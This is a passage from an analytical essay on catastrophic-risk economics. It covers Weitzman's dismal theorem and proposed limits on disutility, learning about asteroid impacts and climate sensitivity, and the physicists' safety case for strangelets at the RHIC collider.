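The result also requires consumption to fall to zero or extremely close to it. At a probability of 10^(−10) and η = 2, the $10 trillion is worth paying only if the impact would leave people with less than 6 × 10^(−10) of what they consume now. Someone who consumes $10,000 a year would be down to six ten-thousandths of a cent. People would die long before consumption fell that far, so the result depends on the utility assigned to consumption levels at which nobody could live.

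### Bounded utility with unbounded marginal utility

If η were below 1, the asteroid would not justify unlimited spending. With η = 0.5, utility is 2√C, which is zero when consumption is zero. To remove a probability q of losing everything, society would give up a share 1 − (1−q)² of its consumption, or about 2q. At q = 10^(−10), that is about $13,000 for the whole world.

The dismal theorem still holds, however, because it concerns marginal utility. With η = 0.5, marginal utility is 1/√C, which goes to infinity as consumption approaches zero. Millner explains the difference with a result that Kenneth Arrow published in 1974. If a utility function is increasing, concave and bounded below, expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite expected payoff. CRRA utility is bounded below when η is below 1. To guarantee that expected marginal utility is also finite, marginal utility must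 be finite at zero consumption. Under CRRA utility it is infinite there for every η above zero.

Limiting utility does not by itself block the theorem, but it does remove most of its practical importance. Suppose people with η = 0.5 and no discounting can store consumption against a 10^(−10) chance of having none. They would pay an infinite price for the first tiny unit, but they would do best to store only about 0.00002 percent of their consumption in total.

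This does little to avoid the problem, because economists usually estimate that η is above 1. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives a range of 1.5 to 4. At those values, both utility and marginal utility need a limit.

### Weitzman's floor under consumption

Weitzman's own remedy is the floor D, which he derives from the VSL-like parameter λ. Weitzman sets the utility of death at zero and measures all other utility from there:

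U(C) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1−η) for C at or above D, and zero below it.

With η = 2, this is 1/D − 1/C. To connect D with λ, he asks how much extra consumption would persuade people to accept a small probability q of death. Call that amount A(q). It must satisfy

(1 − q) · U(1 + A(q)) = U(1).

For very small q, A(q) is λq, where λ = U(1)/U′(1). With η = 2, U(1) is 1/D − 1 and U′(1) is 1, so λ = 1/D − 1 and utility is 1 + λ − 1/C.

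The same function gives the most that people would pay to remove the risk. If they pay a share w of their consumption, they have 1 − w for certain. If they don't pay, they have a 1 − q chance of keeping everything and a probability q of dying. They are indifferent when

1 + λ − 1/(1−w) = (1−q)λ,

which simplifies to

w = qλ / (1 + qλ).

With q = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, the share of consumption worth paying, w, is 5/6, which is Weitzman's figure of 83 percent. With the same λ and Nordhaus's probability of 10^(−10), w is about one ten-millionth, or less than $7 million for the whole world. The table gives w for other values.

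| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 33% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 10^(−4) | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10^(−6) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10^(−10) | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

The share of consumption worth paying depends on q and λ only through their product. When qλ is small, the share is almost exactly qλ for any η above 1. For larger risks, the share also depends on η. At qλ = 5, it is 92 percent with η = 1.5 and 70 percent with η = 3. Higher risk aversion lowers the payment because λ already fixes how bad death is, and people with a higher η find it more painful to give up most of their consumption.

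### Pindyck's cap on marginal utility

Pindyck caps marginal utility at very low levels of consumption and leaves the rest of the utility function unchanged. He argues that it makes sense for marginal utility to become very large as consumption approaches zero, but not infinite. He suggests a cap near the value of a statistical life, or a multiple of it if the catastrophe would also take the lives of future generations.

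He tests this in a deliberately simple climate model. Warming of T degrees leaves a share 1/(1+T) of consumption, so 10°C destroys 91 percent. With η = 2, marginal utility is (1+T)². He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, and sets both to give about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is then 0.7 percent under the exponential distribution and 4.1 percent under the Pareto. For more than 20°C, the chances are 0.0045 percent and 1.7 percent.

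Without a cap, expected marginal utility is 13 times today's on the exponential curve and infinite on the Pareto curve. A cap makes the Pareto value finite too. The table's values come from Pindyck's formulas, with marginal utility held constant above the temperature in the first column. The highest temperatures have no physical meaning and stand for very low consumption.

| Cap begins at | Consumption left | Exponential (thin) | Pareto (fat) |
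|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000°C | 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 0% | 13.0 | infinite |

If the cap begins anywhere up to nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed exponential curve gives the higher value and so justifies more spending on emissions cuts. This is because it makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36 percent chance of more than 2°C, against 23 percent on the Pareto curve. With a low cap, the Pareto curve's extra probability of extreme warming does not make up for this. Pindyck also tries a cap at which marginal utility first jumps to three times its previous level. The thin tail then justifies more spending if the cap begins below about 6°C.

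Pindyck concludes that the debate over whether the tail is fat or thin is misplaced, because the whole distribution matters, together with the damage. Even a thin tail can justify expensive insurance. This is correct, but the cases in which the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one need a low cap on marginal utility. In both versions, it has to stop rising at roughly 115 to 140 times its present level, whereas Weitzman's floor with λ = 100 lets it rise to about 10,000 times that level. When he raises the mean of the exponential curve from 2°C to 3°C, the range in which it gives the higher value extends to about 26°C, but the curve then also has twice the Pareto curve's chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

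The value of a statistical life does not settle where to put the cap, because economists can use the same number in two ways, and the results depend heavily on which form of limit they choose. Suppose a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption. Read literally, Pindyck's suggestion caps marginal utility at 100 times today's level. The cap then begins at 9°C, and the thin tail gives a slightly higher value than the fat tail, 12.5 against 11.9. Weitzman instead uses the number to measure the total loss of utility from death, which puts the floor at 1 percent of consumption. The fat tail then gives 63 and the thin tail 13.

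### Millner's smooth utility function

Weitzman's floor and Pindyck's cap both put a kink in the utility function. Millner avoids this with harmonic absolute risk aversion, or HARA, utility, which is common in finance. For η above 1 it can take the form

U(C) = −(ν + C/η)^(1−η),

where ν is a positive constant. Relative risk aversion is C/(ν + C/η), which is zero when consumption is zero and rises towards η as consumption grows. Weitzman's proof needs relative risk aversion to stay above some positive number, so the theorem does not apply. Utility and marginal utility are both finite even at zero consumption.

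Millner calculates the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption with η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution. As ν rises from 0.001 to 1, the price falls by a factor of about 100 million. When ν is above 1, the price changes little and stays close to that of a unit today. He takes this as an answer to Weitzman's complaint that a limit just replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large number, and suggests a utility function with ν above 1 as a good alternative to CRRA utility.

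But that choice makes total ruin surprisingly mild. With η = 4 and ν = 1, marginal utility at zero consumption is only 2.4 times today's. In Weitzman's terms, λ is about 1.6, so a society would give up only 0.016 percent of its consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything. Individuals facing the same risk of death would pay about 1 percent, which implies a λ of about 100. Matching that requires a ν of about 0.047, and at that value the tail matters a great deal, since halving ν raises marginal utility at zero consumption more than elevenfold. HARA utility removes the infinity, but it can make the answer insensitive to the tail only by treating extinction as a minor loss. Millner says that any particular value of ν needs an ethical justification.

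### Weitzman's reply to any limit

Weitzman objects that nobody knows where to set the limit. How much this matters depends on the probability. At q = 0.005, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 raises the payment from a third of consumption to five sixths, so a policy maker who cannot choose between those values has learned very little. At q = 10^(−10), both values imply a negligible payment.

At a probability of 10^(−10), λ would have to be about 1.8 billion to justify the $10 trillion deflection. At 10^(−1,000,000), it would need a million digits. Any limit that an economist is likely to propose would therefore rule out paying for the deflection in Nordhaus's most extreme cases, even if the limit's exact level is uncertain. But Weitzman's complaint still applies to risks of one in a thousand or one in a hundred, which is where he puts climate change.

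Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses CRRA utility in all his own models and so, by attacking it, admits that his own results depend on a questionable function. This undermines Nordhaus's results less than it seems to, because damage in his model stays mild even at 10°C, and no sensible limit on disutility would change the value of losses that small. The choice of utility function would matter only if Nordhaus also adopted much steeper damages.

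Millner argues more generally that a limit solves the problem. He cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that when utility has both an upper and a lower bound, events of sufficiently small probability cannot change which of two policies is better. If the best and worst outcomes differ in utility by B, changing what happens in events with a total probability of ε changes each policy's expected utility by at most εB. A policy that leads by Δ therefore keeps its lead whenever ε is below Δ/(2B).

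So there is always a probability small enough to ignore, but how small depends on B. Multiplying B by a million makes that probability a million times smaller, and it is also smaller when the two policies are close in value. Millner concludes that a limit removes the dismal theorem entirely for policy choice. A limit does remove the infinity, but the theorem he cites doesn't determine whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is small enough to ignore.

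### From individual to social disutility

Nordhaus treats the small sums societies spend on such dangers as evidence of what they are willing to pay. The United States, for example, spent about $4 million a year tracking asteroids, according to Chicago Policy Review. Millner replies that social disutility might have no limit even if every individual's disutility has one.

He gives each person the utility function −(v + C)^(−φ). The constant v is the same for everyone, while φ measures aversion to risk and varies between people. No individual's utility is infinitely bad, since the worst it can be is −v^(−φ). Millner then adds up these utilities across a population in which φ follows a gamma distribution, which is thin-tailed but has no maximum. The sum is finite only if consumption is above

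C* = e^(−1/θ) − v,

where θ is the variance of φ divided by its mean.

Suppose v is 0.01 and φ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. At today's consumption, the average person then has a relative risk aversion of about 2, the value Weitzman prefers. C* is 0.125, so social welfare is minus infinity once everyone has lost seven eighths of their consumption, although each person's utility is still finite. This happens because φ has no maximum, and disutility grows exponentially with φ, fast enough to outweigh the falling number of people with such high values of φ.

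Millner concludes that the willingness to pay of a few people, such as the officials who set an asteroid budget, may be a poor guide to society's, because a small group is unlikely to include the most risk-averse people.

The infinity itself is not a serious problem, because a real population is finite and so has a most risk-averse member, which keeps total disutility finite. But that one person would account for nearly all of the total. Among 8 billion people with the preferences in this example, the most risk-averse would have a φ of about 13 and a disutility at zero consumption of about 10^26, compared with about 48 for the median person.

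That result depends on how the utilities are scaled before they are added. Millner's formula gives everyone a similar utility at today's consumption but lets ruin be vastly worse for some people than for others. If ruin counted equally for everyone, the sum would have a limit. Choosing between these scales is an ethical decision. Millner acknowledges that his example also assumes that φ has no maximum and that adding up utilities is the right way to make social choices. He does show that small asteroid budgets cannot by themselves establish a limit on social disutility.

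### What a limit on disutility costs

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) examine what one has to accept to ignore small chances of very large stakes. They begin with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks excellent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

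Beckstead and Thomas's "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes recommends turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

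The same argument works for losses. On a negatively reckless theory, a certain disaster is better than a minute chance of a sufficiently worse one. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes this ranking in its definition of fanaticism. Expected value theory can avoid the ranking only if value has a lower limit, which is a limit on disutility. Beckstead and Thomas call this negative timidity.

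Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on disutility has a serious drawback. To adapt one of their examples to losses, suppose that 10 billion years of misery is already close to the limit, and that a coin toss decides between that misery and an hour of happiness. Someone offers to lengthen the misery to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of happiness if the coin lands the other way. With a limit on disutility, the extra misery hardly counts, so the offer can be a good one. Beckstead and Thomas find such extreme risk seeking especially implausible, because additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

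A limit also makes today's decisions depend on things nobody can influence. If distant galaxies already contain an enormous amount of suffering, the universe may be near the limit, and preventing a catastrophe on Earth would hardly improve it. In their example of a utopia, historians are nearly certain that the past was good. If value has an upper limit and the past has already brought the world close to it, benefiting everyone alive achieves almost nothing. A limit designed to stop people from acting on remote possibilities can therefore make it better to help a few people in a way that works only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

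Recklessness also has problems, however, and one applies directly to the dismal theorem. Beckstead and Thomas use the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. The gamble is therefore better than each of its possible results, and someone who had just won any prize would exchange it for a ticket to another such gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either leads to a gamble of this kind or violates an even more basic principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

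Weitzman's distribution of future consumption is a St Petersburg gamble in reverse. With η = 2 and no floor, its expected utility is minus infinity, even though every outcome leaves consumption above zero and so has finite utility. A society with these preferences would rather lose 99.9999 percent of its consumption for certain than take the gamble, even though almost every outcome is better than that loss. This preference is a stronger reason for limiting disutility than the asteroid is, because it arises within Weitzman's own model and does not depend on intuitions about tiny probabilities.

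How objectionable the limit is depends on what it applies to. A limit on how bad low consumption can be for one person is easy to accept, because death ends the decline. Beckstead and Thomas's objections are much stronger against a limit on the total badness of a catastrophe, however many people it harms and for however long. Weitzman's λ is meant to cover the loss of a whole civilisation, and perhaps of all life on Earth. If every future life counts equally, λ grows in proportion to the number of people who would otherwise have lived, so a finite value for each life limits the total only if that number is also limited.

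## Whether learning removes the problem: asteroid surveys and climate sensitivity

A limit on disutility makes the worst outcome finitely bad, but society would still have to spend something on every danger it cannot rule out. Nordhaus's other answer is that society can learn about a danger and change course before the harm becomes irreversible. This works only if observations can distinguish a disastrous future from a harmless one early enough for a remedy to work. Asteroids meet this condition better than anything else on Weitzman's list of catastrophes, but it is disputed whether climate change meets it.

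### From a collision rate to a list of orbits

Before astronomers searched for asteroids systematically, they could estimate only how often large ones hit the Earth. One as large as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits about once in 100 million years, which implies the same small risk every year. Surveys let astronomers assess asteroids individually. Telescopes photograph the same patch of sky repeatedly, and astronomers pick out the moving points, fit an orbit to each and calculate where it will be over the next century. An asteroid whose orbit misses the Earth adds almost nothing to the risk for that period, so most of the remaining risk comes from undiscovered objects.

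NASA estimates that surveys have found about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. No known asteroid larger than 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years. If the undiscovered 5 percent are no more dangerous than the rest, the risk from kilometre-sized asteroids is now about a twentieth of what we would estimate from the collision rate alone.

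The catalogue is much less complete for smaller asteroids. Surveys have found somewhat over 40 percent of the roughly 25,000 that are larger than 140 metres, which is big enough to devastate a region. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of them by 2020. Comets from the outer solar system are another gap, because astronomers may not see one until a year or two before it arrives.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how quickly a survey can settle whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy much of a city. NASA's estimate of the probability that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 percent in late January 2025 and reached 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever given for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate was below 0.01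 percent.

The rise was an ordinary result of better measurement. In a simplified picture, the asteroid's possible positions on that date form a line that crosses the Earth, with every point equally likely. The Earth is 12,700 km wide, so a 1 percent chance of impact means the line is about 1.3 million km long. As new observations shortened the line, the Earth took up a larger share of it, and the probability reached 3.1 percent when the line was about 410,000 km long. Then the line became too short to reach the Earth, and the probability fell sharply.

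The economist Gernot Wagner argues against waiting by imagining an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth. People could probably wait 91 or 92 years before acting and still be fine. He thinks they would act soon anyway, even though technology would improve and later observations might lower the chance to 4 percent. In the real case of asteroid 2024 YR4, space agencies rightly kept observing and launched nothing. But 2024 YR4 could not have ended civilisation, and its chance of impact fell almost to zero, a much larger drop than the one Wagner imagines. His main point is that estimates of the climate's response have not narrowed in this way.

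### Deflection and its price

2024 YR4 was moving away from Earth when astronomers found it, and it was due to fade from view in the spring of 2025 and stay out of view until 2028. If astronomers had not determined whether it would hit Earth before it faded, they would have had to wait until 2028 for good observations, leaving about four years to prepare a deflection.

NASA tested one method in September 2022 by crashing DART, a spacecraft weighing a little under 600 kg, into Dimorphos, a 150-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened the orbit from 11 hours 55 minutes to about 11 hours 23 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success.

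DART changed the speed of the asteroid Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. When a spacecraft pushes an asteroid along its orbit, the displacement is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. At 2.7 millimetres per second, the displacement would take about 25 years to equal the Earth's radius. With less warning, the same method would need a heavier spacecraft or several spacecraft. An asteroid 10 km across has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so DART would hardly have moved it. For asteroids of that size, surveys help mainly by establishing that none is heading for Earth.

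By 2014, NASA's annual spending on the search for asteroids had risen to about $40 million, ten times the $4 million that Nordhaus had cited. In the mid-2020s, NASA requested roughly $250 million a year for planetary defence, mostly for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to find undiscovered asteroids. Nordhaus's figure was therefore a poor measure of what society would pay.

It was also low by Weitzman's own formula. With an annual risk of 1 in 100 million and a λ of 100, the world should be willing to give up a millionth of its consumption, or about $67 million at 2010 levels of output, each year to remove the risk. With a λ of 1,000, the figure is $670 million. Both figures are upper limits on what protection is worth, and a survey that removes most of the risk can cost much less.

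Weitzman used the same collision rate to argue that climate change was the more urgent danger. He put the chance of more than 20°C of warming within two centuries at 1 percent, and said this was roughly 10,000 times the chance of a once-in-100-million-years impact over the same period. Such an impact has a 2 in a million chance of happening in two centuries, so the ratio is 5,000. It would be 10,000 if the asteroid period were one century. This mistake does not affect his argument, but a more serious weakness is that he compares a collision rate based on evidence with a warming figure he called an unbelievably crude estimate.

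### The dispute over mid-course correction

Weitzman accepts that waiting would be sensible for pollutants that leave the air quickly, such as ozone, sulphur dioxide and soot. If carbon dioxide behaved like them, governments could find out how far into the bad tail the planet was heading and then change policy. But in his reply to Nordhaus, he estimates that about 70 percent of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after 10 years, 35 percent after 100, 20 percent after 1,000, 10 percent after 10,000 and 5 percent after 100,000. He calls relying on a later correction "an article of faith". He doubts that governments could shut down emissions quickly, and he knew of no technology that could remove carbon dioxide at large scale. Geoengineering might help in an emergency, but he thinks it has fat-tailed risks of its own.

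Weitzman's figures show that a correction would be slow, but not that it would come too late. Suppose governments discover that the climate is very sensitive after emissions have raised the carbon dioxide concentration by 200 parts per million, and they stop all emissions at once. By his estimates, the excess would fall to about 70 parts per million after a century. The extreme warming would also take time, because a very sensitive climate is slow to reach its final temperature. Some of the excess carbon dioxide would therefore leave the atmosphere before the climate had fully responded to it.

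The same delay makes the danger harder to detect. If the oceans delay most of the extra warming for decades, a very sensitive climate looks much like an ordinary one in the early temperature records. Waiting for a clearer signal also means emitting more in the meantime. But Weitzman grants that acting early can also be an expensive mistake, because investments in carbon-free technology are hard to reverse and might prove partly unnecessary. He wrote in 2009 that learning could in principle decide the whole debate, but that no cost-benefit analysis had treated it formally.

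### Kelly and Tan's model

In *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, Kelly and Tan (2013) tried to determine with a model whether learning removes the problem. They report that Nordhaus expected severe climate change to show in the data within 50 years, early enough to reduce greenhouse gases.

In their model, a planner chooses emissions for the world economy while uncertain about climate sensitivity. Each year's warming depends on greenhouse gases, random weather and a fraction ρ of the previous year's warming. The closer ρ is to 1, the longer warming persists. The sensitivity to a doubling of carbon dioxide is

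S = 0.97 / (1 − ρ).

The planner starts in 2005 with a normal distribution for ρ (mean 0.65, standard deviation 0.13). The mean corresponds to a sensitivity of 2.76°C. As in Roe and Baker's feedback model, this distribution gives sensitivity a fat tail.

Kelly and Tan define the tail as values at least 1.5°C above the planner's current best estimate. Initially this means 4.26°C or more, which the planner gives a 16.5 percent chance. To reject the tail, the planner has to distinguish a ρ of 0.65 from one of 0.77. When the world is 0.73°C warmer than before industrialisation, the higher ρ implies about 0.09°C more warmth the following year than the lower one, while random weather has a standard deviation of 0.11°C. The planner therefore learns little from one year but a lot from ten such comparisons. Even an unremarkable year is evidence against a high ρ in this model, so the planner can learn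 about the tail without seeing a disaster. Weitzman had argued that the tail is hard to learn about because disasters are rare.

If the true sensitivity is 2.76°C, the probability the planner assigns to 4.26°C or more falls from 16.5 percent in 2005 to 1.3 percent in 2010 and 0.02 percent in 2015. Averaged over the sensitivities the planner considers possible, the time needed to reject the tail is about 9 years for 99 percent confidence and about 15 for 99.9 percent. Adding a simple ocean to the model raises these figures to 16 and 24 years. Learning the true value to within 5 percent takes about 80 years, but most of the extra precision makes little difference to policy.

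A planner who could never learn would initially emit 38 percent less than one who knew that climate sensitivity was 2.76°C. The extra cut insures against the tail. A planner who expected to learn would emit only 19 percent less, so learning removes about half of the extra cut. Compared with certainty, uncertainty raises the initial carbon tax by $22.94 a ton without learning and by $8.84 with it.

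The model also includes a case where the early guess is badly wrong. If climate sensitivity is really 5°C, the planner emits too much at first but comes within about 1 percent of the ideal level after some 14 to 17 years. To make up for the early excess, the planner then emits 0.6 or 0.7 percent less than the ideal until 2270. Nordhaus's mid-course correction therefore works in this model. In a second model, Hwang and colleagues found that the stronger the fat tail's effect on policy, the more learning offsets it.

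Several of Kelly and Tan's assumptions make correction easier than it may be in reality. Their planner discounts future welfare by 5 percent a year, so late damage counts for little. At 3 percent, the initial cut is 47 percent without learning and 36 percent with it, so learning removes only a quarter of the insurance. The model also has no tipping points, treats climate sensitivity as the only unknown, and assumes that excess carbon dioxide leaves the air at a constant 0.83 percent a year. The table compares the result with Weitzman's estimates.

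| Years after emission | Still in the air: Weitzman | Still in the air: Kelly and Tan's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 92% |
| 100 | 35% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.02% |

The model's assumptions for the first century are more pessimistic than Weitzman's. After that, almost all the gas disappears in the model, so it leaves out the very long persistence that Weitzman considered a reason not to wait.

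### Climate sensitivity since 2009

Uncertainty about climate sensitivity has not narrowed nearly as much since 2009 as Kelly and Tan projected. With a true value of 2.76°C, their projections put the 95 percent range at 2.5 to 3.2°C by 2020, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of sensitivity exceeding 4.26°C. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) instead described a likely range that had stalled at 1.5 to 4.5°C for over 35 years. An introduction on the website Stand-Up Economist to a paper written with the climate scientist Gerard Roe describes the possibility of a very large long-term response as "stubbornly unyielding".

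In 2021 the IPCC finally narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. Its best estimate was 3°C, as in 2007, and its likely range was 2.5 to 4°C. It put a 90 percent chance on 2 to 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper limit. It combined evidence from the physics of feedbacks, temperatures since industrialisation, climates of the distant past, and models screened against present-day observations. A very high sensitivity has to be consistent with all of this evidence, so combining the four kinds can lower its probability more than any one of them could. Nordhaus had made a similar argument when he objected to averaging the percentiles of 22 studies.

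Climate sensitivity therefore now has a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 5°C, down from 7°C in Weitzman's average. With Weitzman's adjustment for the gases that warming itself releases, the figure is 6.9°C, down from 11.5°C. If the strength of the feedbacks follows a normal distribution that matches the IPCC's best estimate and upper limit, the chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes more than 10°C of warming falls from Weitzman's 5 percent to about 1.4 percent, and the chance of more than 20°C falls from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent. These probabilities are rough because they extrapolate well beyond the range the IPCC assessed.

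A fourfold reduction helps, but how much depends on λ. With η = 2 and λ = 100, dividing Weitzman's 0.5 percent chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe by four lowers the most that people would pay to remove the risk from 33 to 11 percent of consumption. With λ = 1,000, that figure falls only from 83 to 56 percent.

Two later studies point toward higher climate sensitivity. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, found that models with low sensitivity, especially below 2.5°C, fail to reproduce the recent growth in the heat that the Earth retains. This is evidence against the low end of the range, but it doesn't constrain the upper tail. James Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, argue for a sensitivity of 4.5°C ± 0.5°C. If 0.5°C is one standard deviation,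 the chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C is about one in six. Their estimate is well above the IPCC's and suggests that the 2021 limit may not hold.

Learning about climate sensitivity has been much slower than in Kelly and Tan's model, mainly because their planner has only one thing to learn. Real researchers are also unsure how much cooling has come from air pollution, how fast the oceans take up heat, and whether feedbacks will stay the same as the planet warms. A given amount of warming is consistent with low sensitivity and little cooling from pollution, or with high sensitivity and a lot of it. Kelly and Tan acknowledge that having several uncertainties would slow learning, but they could not tell by how much.

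### Why the infinity survives

Kelly and Tan point out that even the fast learning in their model does not remove the divergence in the dismal theorem. For any finite number of observations, the probability density of very high sensitivities still falls only as 1/S². Learning lowers the whole tail without changing its shape. If the standard deviation of ρ falls from 0.13 to 0.03, which is roughly what the projections for 2015 imply, the density far out in the tail falls by a factor of about 2 × 10^27, but dividing an infinite expected loss by that factor still leaves it infinite. The expected loss also remains infinite in Weitzman's own model, although observations do make the tail steeper there.

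Kelly and Tan get finite answers because they ignore warming beyond 26.8°C. At that temperature, their damage formula still leaves 12 percent of consumption. With their η of 1.5, this is the floor Weitzman's formula would give for a λ of about 4, far below the 100 or so that he bases on individual lives. So their result already relies on a strict limit on disutility. A higher limit would justify more insurance at the start, but once the tail had shrunk by 27 orders of magnitude, no proposed λ would make it important.

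That reduction is only as credible as the model behind it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong in a way that leaves the original tail unchanged, perhaps because feedbacks change in a warmer world. Kelly and Tan's planner starts with about a 2 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 10°C. Without other evidence, that chance could then never fall below about 2 in 100,000, however many years of temperatures the planner recorded. If such a sensitivity meant the end of civilisation, a society with η = 2 and a λ of 1,000 would still pay about 2 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. This kind of error is much less likely for asteroid orbits, because astronomers have tested the laws of motion for centuries and can check each prediction the next time the asteroid is visible.

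## Strangelets and particle colliders

Physicists had to judge the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York before it began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. They relied on theory and on similar collisions in nature, because nobody can learn by trial and error whether a particle collider will destroy the Earth.

Public concern began in 1999. Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets* reports that an article about the collider brought many worried letters, one of which asked about miniature black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible, but also mentioned strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press covered the story.

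### How a strangelet might convert the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. A third kind of quark makes more low-energy states available, and this might lower the total energy by more than the extra mass raises it. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would not turn into it by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

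Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how a strangelet might destroy the Earth. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. If that made the strangelet positive, it could capture electrons until it was negative again, then absorb another nucleus. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would sink to the centre of the Earth. At five times that mass it would be larger than an atom and could keep growing whatever its charge. The planet might explode like a supernova and end as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it as they do any other nucleus.

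### The theoretical case for safety

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues give four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest, their preferred charge is negative, and a collision can produce such a lump.

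They consider all four unlikely. Searches had found no strange matter. Surface effects should make small lumps unstable, and the strange quark's extra mass should give them a positive charge. The collisions also reach temperatures of more than a trillion degrees, so making a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

The committee put a number on the last point. At lower energies, each additional proton or neutron makes a cluster of particles about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it perhaps another 5 times rarer. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons would need about 22 strange quarks. Collisions readily produce clusters of two particles, so the chance of getting from there to such a strangelet is roughly

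0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^(−46) per collision.

RHIC's planned 200 billion collisions over ten years would then have a 2 × 10^(−35) chance of producing one. This assumes that the same penalties hold through 18 additional particles.

### Evidence from the Moon and from exploding stars

Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe and colleagues calculate that fast iron nuclei have struck iron on the lunar surface about 10^28 times without destroying the Moon.

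But at RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it produces would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before stopping. The committee allowed for this by assuming a lunar strangelet was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. The resulting limit depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's.

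Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and would later make the stars explode. A galaxy like ours has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, which limits the chance of producing a strangelet to 10^(−19) per collision. If a strangelet consumed a star much more slowly than it would consume the Earth, the limit would be 100 times weaker.

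The last column of the table multiplies each limit by 6 billion, the world population at the time.

| Evidence | Main assumption | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron at lower energies is as dangerous as gold at RHIC | 2 × 10^(−11) | 0.12 |
| Moon | Gold hitting iron at lower energies is as dangerous | 2 × 10^(−6) | 12,000 |
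| Moon | Iron is as dangerous, but only at RHIC's energies | 10^(−5) | 60,000 |
| Moon | Only gold hitting iron at RHIC's energies is as dangerous | none | – |
| Supernovae | Strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 × 10^(−8) | 120 |
| Supernovae | Strangelets destroy stars slowly | 2 × 10^(−6) | 12,000 |

All the lunar limits fail if collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair's center of mass. The supernova limits fail if a strangelet lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to stop in matter at RHIC, but decays before a star can form. Jaffe and colleagues concede that no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" exists. They add, correctly, that the assumptions needed to defeat the limits do not make a disaster more likely. But without such a limit, the case for safety rests mainly on theory.

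### Kent's criticism and Posner's calculation

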